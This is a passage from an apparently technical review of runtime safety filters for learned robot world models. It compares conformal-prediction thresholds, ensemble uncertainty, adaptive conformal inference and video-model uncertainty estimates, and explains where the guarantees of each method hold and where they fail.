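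One of the car experiments gives a less artificial example, in which no recorded car had entered the forbidden area. With the calibrated threshold, the filter recognised 93 per cent of safe states and 95 per cent of unsafe ones. Seo and colleagues then raised the threshold by 0.3. This can only reduce false alarms, so the conformal guarantee still held, but the share of unsafe states that the filter classed as safe rose from 5 to 56 per cent.

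Seo and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that the guarantee applies only to in-distribution data and ensures a low rate of false positives. They call it a "component-level" assurance, which covers the detection of unfamiliar transitions but not the whole filter, since the filter also depends on the approximations of reinforcement learning. They assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and encounters no unknown disturbances or visual distractions. They add that the model may wrongly predict even a familiar transition.

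The absence of an alarm is therefore a reason to proceed only if the ensemble's members disagree in unfamiliar situations. The evidence that they do comes from the experiments, not from the conformal theorem.

### Calibrating on recorded hazards

Conformal prediction can also limit the more dangerous error if engineers have examples of it. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) calibrate a filter on actions known to be unsafe. They test it on a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze, with a randomly placed block that is visible to the camera. An action counts as unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards.

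A classifier gives each latent state and action a danger score. Mootz and colleagues scored one recorded hazard from each of 598 episodes and set the threshold at the 11th smallest score. A new hazard then has at most a 2 per cent chance of scoring below the threshold and passing the filter. In the test, 1.8 per cent of hazards passed.

This bound is an average over all hazards of the recorded kind. The filter passed 15 per cent of the hazards that existed only because of the block, because the world model's encoder had not kept the block's position. Mootz and colleagues compared 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, so that the same action was safe in one and hazardous in the other. The filter made the same decision in both scenes of every pair. No classifier, value function or ensemble using only this latent state could do much better, because the latent states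 of the two scenes are almost identical.

Training a second encoder on the safety labels alone cut the share of block hazards that passed the filter to 3 per cent, and the share of safe actions it refused from 30 to 16 per cent. With this filter, the planner reached 72 per cent of its reachable goals, compared with 39 per cent for the filter on the world model's own latent state.

The method needs at least 49 recorded hazards for a 2 per cent bound. These are easy to collect in a simulator, but a Jenga robot would have to knock over 49 towers for calibration. New hazards must also be exchangeable with the recorded ones, so the bound does not cover kinds of hazard that nobody has recorded. Mootz and colleagues recorded random actions and leave the extension to a planner's actions for future work, so policy-induced shift can break this bound too.

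### Uncertainty that fades during a rollout

UNISafe therefore depends on its ensemble to detect unfamiliar situations. Berger and colleagues tested how well such an ensemble works when the world model predicts many steps ahead without new images. Their four simulated control tasks were to swing up a pole on a cart and to make a cheetah, a hopper and a walker move. They trained the world model five times per task with different random seeds, in two versions of the recurrent design used by UNISafe and by Dreamer, a widely used family of world models. Each world model had a separate ensemble of five networks that predicted one step ahead.

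For every trained model, Berger and colleagues picked the 10 starting states with the lowest disagreement and the 10 with the highest. They ran 10 imagined rollouts of 50 steps from each. To measure the physical error, they trained a decoder to predict body-part positions from the latent state, executed the same actions in the simulator, and compared the decoded positions with the simulated ones.

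From familiar starts, ensemble disagreement stayed low for all 50 steps while the physical error grew. From unfamiliar starts, disagreement was high at first but quickly fell to the level of familiar rollouts, while the physical error kept growing. Checking disagreement late in the rollout would therefore have revealed nothing unusual in either case.

Across 5,000 rollouts per task, the world models also predicted higher rewards, on average, than the same actions earned in the simulator. When the models received a new image at every step, their reward predictions were accurate.

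Berger and colleagues explain these results by an attractor effect, in which imagined rollouts drift towards regions of the latent space that the training data covers well. Suppose a world model imagines the wet-road car entering a bend at 90 km/h, a situation absent from its training data. A few steps later, the imagined images might show the car driving normally round a gentle bend. The training data covers that situation well, so all five networks make similar predictions about what comes next, although the real car has left the road. Since the well-covered regions often correspond to successful behaviour, the effect could also explain the inflated rewards.

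The evidence for this explanation is qualitative. Berger and colleagues took the best training run for each task, projected its latent states onto two dimensions and plotted how individual rollouts moved. A latent rollout from an unfamiliar start joined the main flow of familiar states. With an ensemble that used measured states, a rollout from such a start became unstable and its uncertainty stayed high. Berger and colleagues describe these plots as observations, not definitive findings.

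The gap between disagreement and physical error was measured directly, so it doesn't depend on that explanation. Some of the measured error may come from the decoder, which can be inaccurate on unusual latent states, but probably not all of it, since the predicted rewards were also too high when checked against the simulator.

### Consequences for UNISafe

UNISafe's value function learns from imagined rollouts that each begin with a recorded image and last up to 30 steps, or 20 for the car. These are shorter than the 50-step rollouts that Berger and colleagues studied. Because the value equation takes a minimum, a single step above the uncertainty threshold makes the whole rollout count as a failure, even if later steps look familiar. A sudden departure from reality therefore does little harm, as long as the networks disagree when it happens.

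Gradual departures are harder to catch. Each predicted step may be slightly wrong while the ensemble's disagreement stays below the threshold, until the rollout reaches a familiar, safe state that the real robot would never have reached. The value function then overestimates how safe the starting state is. The limit on accumulated uncertainty that Frauenknecht and colleagues use for measured states would help only if the small disagreements added up to a noticeable total, which is doubtful if the networks agree almost perfectly in familiar regions. Berger and colleagues did not test UNISafe, so their results don't show how often this happens there.

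The check on D during operation is less vulnerable to this problem because it starts from the current image and looks only one step ahead, where Berger and colleagues consider disagreement informative. In their tests, predictions from familiar starts stayed accurate as long as new images kept arriving. From unfamiliar starts, the error was large at first and shrank as the images corrected the latent state. The latent state may therefore be wrong when a robot suddenly enters an unfamiliar situation, which is when it most needs the check.

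UNISafe's other check, on the safety value, still depends on what the value function learned from imagined rollouts. If a Jenga move has a predictable next step but makes the tower fall two seconds later, only the value function can block the move.

A new image also helps only if the encoder represents what the image shows. Hansen and Wang describe "perceptual hallucination", in which the encoder replaces an unfamiliar scene with the nearest familiar one before any prediction begins. Given a maze outside its training data, a world model might reproduce the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze it was trained on. An ensemble that predicts from the encoder's latent state would then agree on a path through a real wall.

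Hansen and Wang suggest a test for this that doesn't need an ensemble. It decodes the predicted latent state into an image, encodes that image again and measures how much the latent state has changed. A large change suggests that the prediction doesn't correspond to any scene the model can represent. The change rose with the actual prediction error on 9,000 held-out sequences from the training tasks. The test would probably miss the error when an encoder replaces the real maze with a familiar one, because the familiar maze passes through decoding and encoding unchanged.

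None of these checks can detect a change in dynamics that doesn't change the image. In *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026), a simulated car reached a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training, and UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the car crashed.

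## Correcting trust from errors observed while acting

On the slippery patch, the car moved further between one camera image and the next than the world model had predicted, so the prediction no longer matched the new image. Cao and Bansal use this mismatch to decide how cautious a latent safety filter should be at the next step. Fisac and colleagues had already checked a quadrotor's disturbance bound in flight, but they only had to track one measured acceleration.

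### Judging an action by the worst nearby state

The filter has the usual world model, safety value function and safety policy. At every step it works like this:

1. The encoder infers the current latent state from the new image. The distance between this state and the one the world model predicted is the latent error.
2. The filter adds the error to its record and computes a radius from the errors so far.
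3. The world model predicts the latent state that the planned action leads to.
4. The filter searches all latent states within the radius of that prediction for the one with the lowest safety value.
5. If even this lowest value is above a threshold, the planned action goes ahead. Otherwise the safety policy takes over.

Suppose the predicted state has a safety value of 0.5, the threshold is 0.2, and the value falls by 0.1 per unit of latent distance in the worst direction. The lowest value within a radius of 1 is 0.4, so the action goes ahead. If the radius is 4 instead, the lowest value is 0.1 and the safety policy takes over.

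The radius also has a cap, because a very wide search would reach latent states that correspond to no physical scene. Engineers calibrate the cap on recorded trajectories, much like UNISafe's threshold. With no errors on record, the filter starts with the radius at the cap, then reduces it if the model predicts well.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Cao and Bansal set the radius to a quantile of past errors and adjust the quantile's level after every step. They do this with adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). A fixed quantile would be valid only if the errors were exchangeable.

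Let α be the share of misses the engineers will accept, where a miss is an error larger than the radius. The method keeps a working level αₜ and uses the 1 − αₜ quantile of past errors as the radius. After each step it updates the level:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and λ is the step size. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.04, which tends to widen the radius. Any other step raises αₜ by 0.01. Four steps without a miss therefore cancel one miss, so αₜ stays level only if one step in five is a miss.

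The working level can't drift away for good. Below 0, the radius is infinite, so no error can exceed it and αₜ rises again. Above 1, every step counts as a miss and αₜ falls. So αₜ always stays between −λ and 1 + λ. Adding up the updates over T steps then gives

$$\left|\frac{\text{misses}}{T} - \alpha\right| \;\le\; \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\lambda}{T\lambda}$$

This argument doesn't depend on where the errors come from, so it holds for any sequence of data, including one produced by a change in the dynamics or by the filter's own interventions.

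Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of share prices, with a target coverage of 90 per cent. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, a fixed quantile failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive one kept coverage near the target when averaged over two-year windows. With their step size of 0.005, the formula guarantees a miss rate within 10 percentage points of the target only after 1,810 trading days, or about seven years, though the measured rate was much steadier than the guarantee requires.

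### A long-run rate and the next step

The guarantee for adaptive conformal inference limits only the total number of misses. It therefore allows a rule that sets an infinite radius on four of every five steps and a radius of zero on the fifth. This rule misses about one step in five, but a miss is practically certain on every fifth step. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the guarantee a weaker one, for cases where the shift is arbitrary and unknown.

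Misses tend to come together when the dynamics change. Suppose the errors have stayed near 1 for 100 steps, αₜ is 0.2, and the road becomes slippery so that every error is now 3. The next step is a miss and lowers αₜ to 0.16, but the 84 per cent quantile of the recorded errors is still near 1, so the step after that is a miss too. The radius reaches 3 only after four misses, when αₜ is 0.04. The wet-road car predicts every tenth of a second, so this takes 0.4 seconds, during which the car travels about 9 m at 80 km/h.

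A larger step size shortens the delay but makes the radius less stable. Gibbs and Candès prove a result about single steps by assuming that conditions change according to a stable random process, the quantile function stays fixed, and the method has run long enough to settle. The chance of a miss at a given step is then α on average, and a bound limits how much it typically differs from α. Even if conditions never change and the quantiles are perfect, this bound is about 16 percentage points for a step size of 0.05. With a target of 20 per cent, the chance of a miss could therefore be 36 per cent at some steps. Gibbs and Candès don't expect their assumptions to hold exactly in any real setting.

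### The combined bound for a ten-second episode

In Cao and Bansal's filter, an error can fall outside the radius because it exceeds the adaptive quantile or because it exceeds the cap. Their theorem adds the limits for both:

$$\Pr\left[\frac{\text{steps outside the radius}}{T} \le \alpha + \alpha_{\text{traj}} + \frac{\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)+\lambda}{T\lambda}\right] \ge 1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$$

The two new levels, α_traj and α_cal, come from calibrating the cap. With probability at least 1 − α_cal, at most a fraction α_traj of the errors in a new trajectory like the recorded ones exceed the cap.

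On a real robot arm, Cao and Bansal used α = 0.2, λ = 0.05 and 0.25 for both calibration levels. The arm made 15 decisions per second, so a ten-second episode would have 150 steps. The last term is then 0.85/7.5 = 0.113, and the sum is 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.113 = 0.563. With a probability of at least 75 per cent, errors fall outside the radius on at most 56 per cent of the steps, or 84 of the 150. A longer episode lowers this limit, but never below 45 per cent. The theorem gives no limit for the remaining episodes, which could be up to a quarter of the total.

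The theorem gives no probability that the next action is safe, so it helps a gate very little in judging that action. The 84 steps could include every step on which the filter let the planned action through, or the half second in which an accident happens. Even when the error is inside the radius, the action may be unsafe, because the safety value function was learned from the same world model and may be wrong about the states in the search. The radius does measure how badly the model has predicted recently, so it makes sense to be more careful when it grows.

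Fixing the radius at the cap would give a stronger guarantee that, with the same probability, at most 25 per cent of steps fall outside it. Adaptation can only make the radius smaller than the cap. This lets the filter interfere less when the model predicts well, but it lowers the guaranteed coverage.

The theorem also requires the new trajectory to be exchangeable with the calibration trajectories, and a slippery patch would violate this requirement. Without the cap, the limit of 31 per cent from adaptive conformal inference would still hold for these 150 steps, however the dynamics changed. But the radius could then become infinite, in which case the filter would hand control to the safety policy.

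### The slippery patch and the vase

For the slippery-patch test, the world model learned from 1,500 simulated drives on a surface without the patch. Cao and Bansal show a run in which the car enters the patch at the tenth step. The car hit the obstacle with UNISafe, with the plain latent filter of Nakamura and colleagues, and with ACoFi, which monitors the learned safety value. UNISafe's score was about the same inside the patch as outside it. The latent error rose sharply on entry, and with the new filter the safety policy steered the car away in time. The run clearly illustrates how the mechanism works, but one run is not enough to estimate how often it succeeds.

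The second test used a simulated robot arm, which had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model had learned from 3,000 scripted attempts, 1,286 of them failures. In conditions like those in training, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. In one attempt, the plain filter reacted only when the vase had tilted too far to recover. The new filter took over earlier. Cao and Bansal decoded the worst latent state it had found into an image, which showed the vase toppling.

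They then deliberately created a mismatch by changing the world model's time step from 0.1 seconds to 0.2 or 0.05, or by giving it images that were up to four steps old. The new filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than the plain filter and ACoFi. UNISafe had the lowest failure rate, but it left many episodes unfinished because its disagreement score kept crossing the threshold, so the safety policy repeatedly took over and the arm stalled.

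The new filter also left more episodes unfinished under these changes, partly because the task policy had never learned to resume after an intervention. Cao and Bansal point out that a robot can continue after an unfinished attempt but cannot undo a failure. If breaking a vase is bad enough, UNISafe may therefore be the better choice in this test. The artificial changes also favour the new filter somewhat, since they directly create the mismatch that it measures.

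### Throwing a tomato

In the hardware test, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. In each of three conditions, Cao and Bansal replayed recorded commands from 20 successful and 20 failed throws under each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs.

- *Ordinary throws.* All four filters prevented a substantial number of the failures.
- *Forceful throws.* The arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the dustpan. The plain filter and ACoFi prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the new filter prevented most of them. The jerk was an unfamiliar action, which an ensemble can detect.
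- *Delayed images.* The world model received images that were ten steps old, a delay of two thirds of a second. The best of the earlier filters prevented only half as many failures as the new one. In the run that Cao and Bansal plot, UNISafe's score stayed below its threshold although the latent error was high throughout. They suspect that old images still look familiar to the ensemble.

Searching for the worst state raised the computing time to about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the other filters. This is still fast enough for 15 decisions per second.

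As in the Jenga test, recorded commands can't respond to an intervention, so the replays don't show whether the robot can finish its task after one. Cao and Bansal note that the replays therefore gave UNISafe no opportunity to stall as it did in the simulation.

### Errors that come too late or don't show

Cao and Bansal state that their method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee. The radius grows only after a prediction has failed, so the method can prevent an accident only if a prediction fails early enough to serve as a warning. The slippery car drove some distance before it reached the obstacle, which left time for such a warning. If the ice began right at the edge of a cliff, the first large error might come when the car could no longer stop.

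The filter's interventions can also break the exchangeability that the cap requires. If the 30 calibration trajectories contain no recovery movements, the safety policy takes the robot into states that the calibration didn't cover. The same policy-induced shift, with the same circular dependence, invalidated the fixed conformal margin for barrier controllers.

The error can be large even when the model is still reliable. When the arm gripped the dustpan, the tomato bounced chaotically and the latent error jumped, although nothing was wrong. The latent error combines randomness in the system with gaps in what the model has learned, whereas an ensemble is meant to separate the two.

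A small error can also be misleading. Mootz and colleagues point out that a monitor of model error can only compare information that the encoder keeps. Their encoder dropped the position of a block, so the predicted and inferred latent states both lacked it and could match perfectly while the ball rolled into the block. In Cao and Bansal's world model, the encoder receives the previous prediction along with the new image, so a wrong prediction may influence the state used to check it.

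### Monitoring the safety value

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies the same update rule to a different error. Its method, Adaptive Conformal Filtering (ACoFi), predicts the safety value of an action before the robot takes it, then recomputes the value from the new latent state after the next image. If the prediction was too high, the difference counts as an error. ACoFi uses a quantile of these errors as a margin, which raises the threshold the next planned action must pass. The margin starts at zero, whereas Cao and Bansal's radius starts at its maximum.

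Huriot and colleagues tested ACoFi on a simulated car that had to pass two obstacles, with random changes to its speed and steering that were absent from training. The table gives the average number of steps per run, out of about 600, on which the learned safety value was too low.

| Change from training | No filter | Fixed threshold | ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
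| Steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Speed and steering | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

In a harder driving task with 1,000 steps per run, the safety value was too low on 287 steps without a filter, 140 with a fixed threshold and 36 with ACoFi at α = 0.2. With either filter, the car reached only about 1.2 goals per run, down from 5.9 without one.

These figures count low values of the learned function, not collisions, and ACoFi's guarantee has the same limitation. It says that, in the long run, planned actions lead to a learned value below the chosen threshold on at most a share α of all steps, which Huriot and colleagues call a soft guarantee. They also apply this bound to just the steps on which the planned action went ahead, but that doesn't follow. If planned actions go ahead on half the steps and α is 0.2, up to 40 per cent of those actions could lead to a value below the threshold.

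The guarantee applies to real safety only if errors in the learned value reflect changes in real safety, which Huriot and colleagues explicitly assume. This assumption failed on the slippery patch. ACoFi's error stayed at zero for several steps after the car sped up, because the prediction and the later value both came from a function that was trained in an incorrect world model and whose output indicated that the car was getting safer.

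### Giving severe violations more weight

A near miss and a serious accident change αₜ by the same amount. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, replace errₜ with

$$L_t = \text{err}_t\,(1+\beta c_t)$$

where cₜ is the cost of violating the safety limit, between 0 and 1, and β sets how much that cost matters. With α = 0.1, a step size of 0.01 and β = 100, a harmless miss lowers the working level by 0.009. A miss that comes with a violation of cost 0.05 lowers it by 0.059.

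This method limits real violations because it measures the safety margin directly instead of learning it in a latent space. The controller may choose only actions whose predicted safety margin is at least the current error bound. If the system still violates its limit, the prediction was wrong by more than the bound, so every violation is also a miss. In the long run, violations therefore occur on at most a share α of steps, and their average cost is at most α/β.

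For the proof to hold, some action must meet this condition in every state the system can reach, even when the error bound is at its largest. Wu and colleagues argue that a recovery policy such as emergency braking or hovering provides one. The car on the wet road may have no such action in the middle of a bend.

In a simulated task with a car in a valley and a target violation rate of 10 per cent, the car left its permitted range of positions and speeds on 1.5 per cent of 10,000 steps, compared with 6.0 per cent under the standard update. The average cost was 0.0008, under the proven limit of 0.001. The car can return to the permitted range after a violation. In tasks where a single violation ends the run, a limit on the long-run frequency of violations is of little use.

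### Estimating the hidden friction

The methods so far adjust a margin and leave the learned safety value or prediction mostly unchanged. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) also corrects the dynamics model itself. Its model is a weighted sum of fixed neural networks, and recent transitions determine the weights. If friction or mass differs from training, the weights change within the episode, without retraining.

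When the robot is close to a hazard, a shield samples several actions from the policy and predicts the outcome of each. It subtracts a margin based on adaptive conformal inference from the predicted distance to the hazard, then picks one of the best actions that remain safe. If none remain safe, it takes the action with the highest score.

Kwon and colleagues tested the shield on simulated robots whose gravity, friction, mass and other hidden parameters lay outside the training range, and added obstacles. The shield, combined with a training method that discourages risky actions, gave a good balance of reward and safety in all four tasks. The rival methods were given the true hidden parameters. The combined method made episodes take 5 to 45 per cent longer to compute.

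Their theorem limits the average rate of unsafe steps to δ + ε̄(1 − δ), where δ is the chosen miss rate and ε̄ is the average probability that no action passes the shield. With δ = 0.02, as in the experiments, and an assumed ε̄ of 0.05, the limit is 6.9 per cent. The theorem assumes that at every step the prediction error stays within the margin with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof relies on adaptive conformal inference for this per-step guarantee, but that method guarantees only a long-run rate.

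A limit on the average is possible without that assumption. If an action passes the shield and still turns out unsafe, the error must have exceeded the margin. The share of unsafe steps is therefore at most the share of misses plus the share of steps on which no action passes. In the example, this is about 7 per cent if the run is long enough. A limit for the current action would still need the assumed probability. Neither limit covers the first 100 steps of each episode, when the shield is still collecting errors and doesn't yet apply the margin.

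## Video world models that report their own uncertainty

Detecting errors while a robot acts is too late if the action can't be undone. A video world model can show the likely outcome beforehand. It takes the current camera images and a sequence of planned actions, then generates the images the cameras would record if the robot carried out those actions. A robot can use it to preview its next second of movement, and engineers can run a whole policy inside it before installing the policy on a robot. The gate then applies to a plan or a deployment instead of a single control step.

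### Previewing a plan

Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *WAtcher*, built a gate for the plans of robot arms:

1. The policy proposes 16 commands, about one second of movement.
2. The policy's own video model generates a low-resolution image of the outcome.
3. A small network called Safe-Guard reads the current images, the robot's state, the commands and the imagined outcome. It gives a risk score to each command and to the whole sequence.
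4. If the highest score is below a threshold, the robot executes the commands. Otherwise it retreats a short way and the policy proposes a new sequence.

Safe-Guard learned from about 25,000 sequences, most of them simulated, labeled with the collisions and dropped objects that occurred when the robot executed them. Because these labels come from execution, it can learn to discount errors that the video model makes regularly.

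In 400 simulated trials, the policy alone caused a hazard 27.0 per cent of the time. This fell to 16.8 per cent with a version of Safe-Guard that didn't use the imagined outcome, and to 10.8 per cent with the full version. On four tasks Safe-Guard had not been trained on, the full version reduced the hazard rate from 29.8 to 17.3 per cent. The imagined outcome helped most with slips and falls, which are rarely evident from the commands alone. In 60 runs on a real arm, staged hazards fell from 43 to 6.

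The gate still passed 18 per cent of the hazardous sequences proposed in simulation. Its score measures how risky a plan looks, not whether the predicted outcome is reliable. The gate reduced hazards in these tests, but the results do not guarantee a limit on them.

### Testing a policy before deployment

According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), it takes about 356 real trials of each policy to tell one that succeeds 60 per cent of the time from one that succeeds 70 per cent. Simulated trials are cheaper. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) ran eight versions of a policy in a video model and compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials. The video model ranked the versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real ones.

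The team also edited hazards into the starting images. In one generated video, the robot reached for a red block and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. The real robot did the same when the team rebuilt these scenes with props, so a simulated accident can be a good reason not to deploy a policy.

A video without accidents is weaker evidence, because the model may have failed to generate one. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe video models that show an object rising with the gripper even though the gripper missed it. They altered recorded movements to create 160 test cases, and human annotators found implausible interactions in 48 per cent of the videos from their initial model. Further training against a network that recognises such defects cut the share to 6 per cent. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues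 (2026) attribute the bias towards success to training data made up mostly of successful demonstrations.

A video model that shows failures as successes can lead to the worse of two policies being deployed. Suppose policy A grasps a cup 60 per cent of the time, and the model shows half of A's misses as successful grasps. A's predicted success rate is then 80 per cent. Policy B succeeds 75 per cent of the time, and the model correctly shows it knocking the cup over in the remaining cases. A gate that deploys the policy with the higher predicted rate picks A, even though B is better. An invented collision would instead block a safe plan, which usually causes a delay but no damage.

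A video simulator that ranks familiar policies correctly may not do so for a new one. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator may misrank a controller that visits new states or exploits errors in the video. Policy-induced shift can therefore also affect the test meant to precede deployment.

### C3 and proper scoring rules

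The gate could disregard videos based on an uncertainty estimate. Training an ensemble of video models with billions of parameters is usually too expensive. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead introduces C3, a method developed at Princeton that trains a single model to estimate its own accuracy.

The video model predicts in a latent space, where many numbers describe each frame. Recorded movements come with the true video, so one can check whether each predicted number is within a tolerance ε of the true one. A second network, called a probe, takes the video model's internal features and the planned actions as input and estimates the probability that each predicted number is within that tolerance.

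The probe learns from a proper scoring rule, a penalty for probability forecasts that is lowest on average when the forecast equals the true probability. One such rule is the Brier score, (q − y)², where q is the forecast and y is 1 if the prediction was accurate and 0 if it wasn't. Suppose the true probability is 0.7:

- A forecast of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.
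- A forecast of 1.0 has an average penalty of 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30.

Overstating the confidence therefore brings a larger penalty. If the penalty were the absolute difference between q and y, the average would be 0.42 for the accurate confidence and 0.30 for the overstated one, so training would reward overconfidence.

C3 then turns the probabilities into a heat map over the pixels. It encodes plain red, green and blue images into the latent space, mixes them according to the probe's confidence, and decodes the mixture with the same decoder that produces the video. According to the project page of *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, blue means confidence that the video is accurate, green means confidence that it is inaccurate, and red means uncertainty. A gate should therefore treat both green and red as warnings. In one example, the map was red where the generated robot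 picked up a carrot that had appeared from nowhere.

### Calibration without detection

Probability forecasts are calibrated if, for example, 80 per cent of the predictions given 80 per cent confidence are accurate. (In conformal prediction, calibration instead means setting an error bound from held-out data.) To measure how well calibrated the forecasts are, Mei and colleagues sort them into 20 bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of accurate predictions. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin, and the maximum calibration error is the largest gap.

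On 83 test recordings from DROID, a varied collection of robot-arm data, the expected error was 0.073 and the maximum was 0.174. On 110 test recordings from the Bridge dataset, confidence also closely matched accuracy, though the probe was somewhat underconfident when the tolerance was strict.

The team then recorded 50 movements of a real arm in a toy kitchen, ten for each of five changes from the Bridge data:

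- *Background:* unfamiliar objects, such as sports equipment, behind the scene.
- *Lighting:* different colours of light.
- *Clutter:* more objects around the robot.
- *Target object:* new objects to grasp, or familiar ones in new positions.
- *Gripper:* a towel or soft toys attached to it.

Across these recordings, the expected calibration error was 0.100 and the maximum was 0.171, so the probabilities stayed fairly well calibrated even where the video was visibly worse.

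A well-calibrated probe can still fail to detect unfamiliar input. If 90 per cent of predictions were accurate overall, a probe that always output 0.9 would be perfectly calibrated but could never flag an unfamiliar input. C3's confidence tends to fall as the error rises, but the relationship is loose, with correlations of −0.37 and −0.17 for two versions on Bridge and −0.15 on DROID, where −1 would be perfect. In a separate comparison, the spread among repeated videos of the same actions correlated slightly more strongly with the error than C3's confidence did (0.42 against −0.36), but measuring it requires generating several videos.

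The evidence for detection under the five changes is mainly visual. For example, the heat map showed growing uncertainty as the arm approached an unfamiliar skeleton in the background. Using this uncertainty to decide whether to act on a prediction would also require an alarm threshold, with measured rates of missed and false alarms.

Like marginal coverage, the expected calibration error is an average that can hide errors where they matter most. Suppose 5 per cent of the predictions concern the gripper touching a cup, and the probe is 90 per cent confident in those cases but right only 30 per cent of the time. This adds at most 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 to the calibration error, less than half the figure for DROID.

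C3 offers no safety guarantee. Mei and colleagues write that its theoretical calibration holds only within the training distribution, and their proof also assumes that training finds the best possible probe. C3 estimates the probability that small parts of the image are accurate, but a gate requires a prediction of whether the cup will fall. The five changes tested were all visible, and the objects on the gripper barely affected how the arm moved. The test therefore covers new inputs but not changes in dynamics that are invisible to the camera.

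### Recovering the actions from the video

Tseng, Hussein and colleagues (2026), in *SC3-Eval*, check a generated video by working backwards. Their model can predict video from actions and also infer actions from video. During a simulated test, the policy proposes actions and the model generates the frames. The model then infers from those frames what the actions must have been. The uncertainty score is the average distance between the proposed actions aᵢ and the inferred ones âᵢ over the l actions of a segment:

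$$U = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l}\|a_i-\hat a_i\|$$

The rollout stops when U exceeds a threshold, because the video no longer follows the commands. Tseng and colleagues call U an empirical indicator of reliability, not a calibrated probability.

They trained the model on 381 hours of a robot clearing a table, with utensils going into one bin and rubbish into another. They then tested seven policies, three of them on a task that swapped the bins. Human annotators judged whether the robot followed the instruction, lifted the object and placed it correctly in both generated and real runs.

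The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.929 overall, compared with 0.871 when no rollout was stopped early. These figures compare success rates, so they support the uncertainty score only indirectly. They don't measure how closely U follows the error in the video. The threshold also matters:

| Threshold for U | Rollouts stopped | Correlation, familiar task | Correlation, reversed task |
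|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.956 | 0.853 |
| 0.05 | 2.2% | 0.974 | 0.881 |
| 0.02 | 4.9% | 0.984 | 0.870 |
| 0.01 | 10.2% | 0.941 | 0.902 |

The strictest threshold worked best on the reversed task, which was unfamiliar. It worked worst on the familiar task, probably because it stopped rollouts that would have correctly ended in success. Stopping early helped on the unfamiliar task, which is modest evidence that U detects unreliable video.

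The correlations are high partly because the team pooled three success rates from each policy, and following an instruction is much easier than placing an object. One policy, for example, followed 95 per cent of its instructions but placed only 13 per cent of the objects. A simulator that reproduced only this difference in difficulty would still achieve some correlation.

Individual generated runs matched the real ones less well. Annotators sorted each run by its first failure, if any. The generated run fell into the same category as the real one 56 per cent of the time, averaged over the four categories, but only 31 per cent of the time for placing failures. Some mismatch is unavoidable, because two real runs from the same start can also end differently. The method is therefore better suited to ranking policies than to vetoing a particular plan. It is also too slow to check a plan in progress,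 since it takes 2.3 seconds to simulate 1.6 seconds of movement.

The backward check can fail to detect an invented grasp because the inferred actions describe only how the gripper moves, turns and opens. If the video shows the gripper moving exactly as commanded while a cup it missed rises with it, U may stay low and the rollout may count as a success.

### Boards and dice with known odds

Many actions have several possible outcomes, so a gate may have to generate several videos and count how many end badly. That works only if the outcomes occur in the videos about as often as in reality. *CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine scenes with known odds, including dice, roulette and Galton boards, in which a ball bounces through rows of pegs into a bin. Six video models each generated 32 videos per scene from the same starting image and text, and another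 AI model identified the outcomes.

Of the 44 combinations of model and scene with enough usable videos, 28 deviated significantly from the true odds. Most models put the ball in the central bin of the Galton boards far more often than the correct 24.6 per cent. Veo 3.1 rolled the same number in all 32 of its dice videos. HappyHorse-1.0 did send a ball left and right equally often at a fork, but no model was best on every scene. The other 16 combinations may also be miscalibrated, because 32 videos are only enough to detect large deviations.

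These models take text as input, not robot commands, so the results are only indirect evidence about robot simulators. However, one of the six, Cosmos3-Super, is in the same family as the model Tseng and colleagues started from.

*CaliBench* and C3 also measure different kinds of calibration. A video model that always shows a fair die landing on six has the wrong odds, but a probe could still correctly estimate a one in six chance that the video matches the real roll. The gate would receive the probe's warning but no information about which other outcomes to expect.

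Even a perfect simulator can miss rare accidents if it generates too few videos. If a plan has a 1 per cent chance of knocking over a glass, 32 videos sampled with the correct odds will show no accident 72 per cent of the time. It takes 299 videos to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. A model that favours the most common outcome may never show the accident, and the gate would then let the plan through.

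*StressDream* (2026) searches for such accidents directly. It adjusts the video model's initial random noise to steer the video towards a bad outcome described in text, while keeping the video plausible according to the model. This can reveal dangers that ordinary sampling misses, but it doesn't show how probable they are, and it can only find events the model can generate.

### Correcting the simulator with real trials

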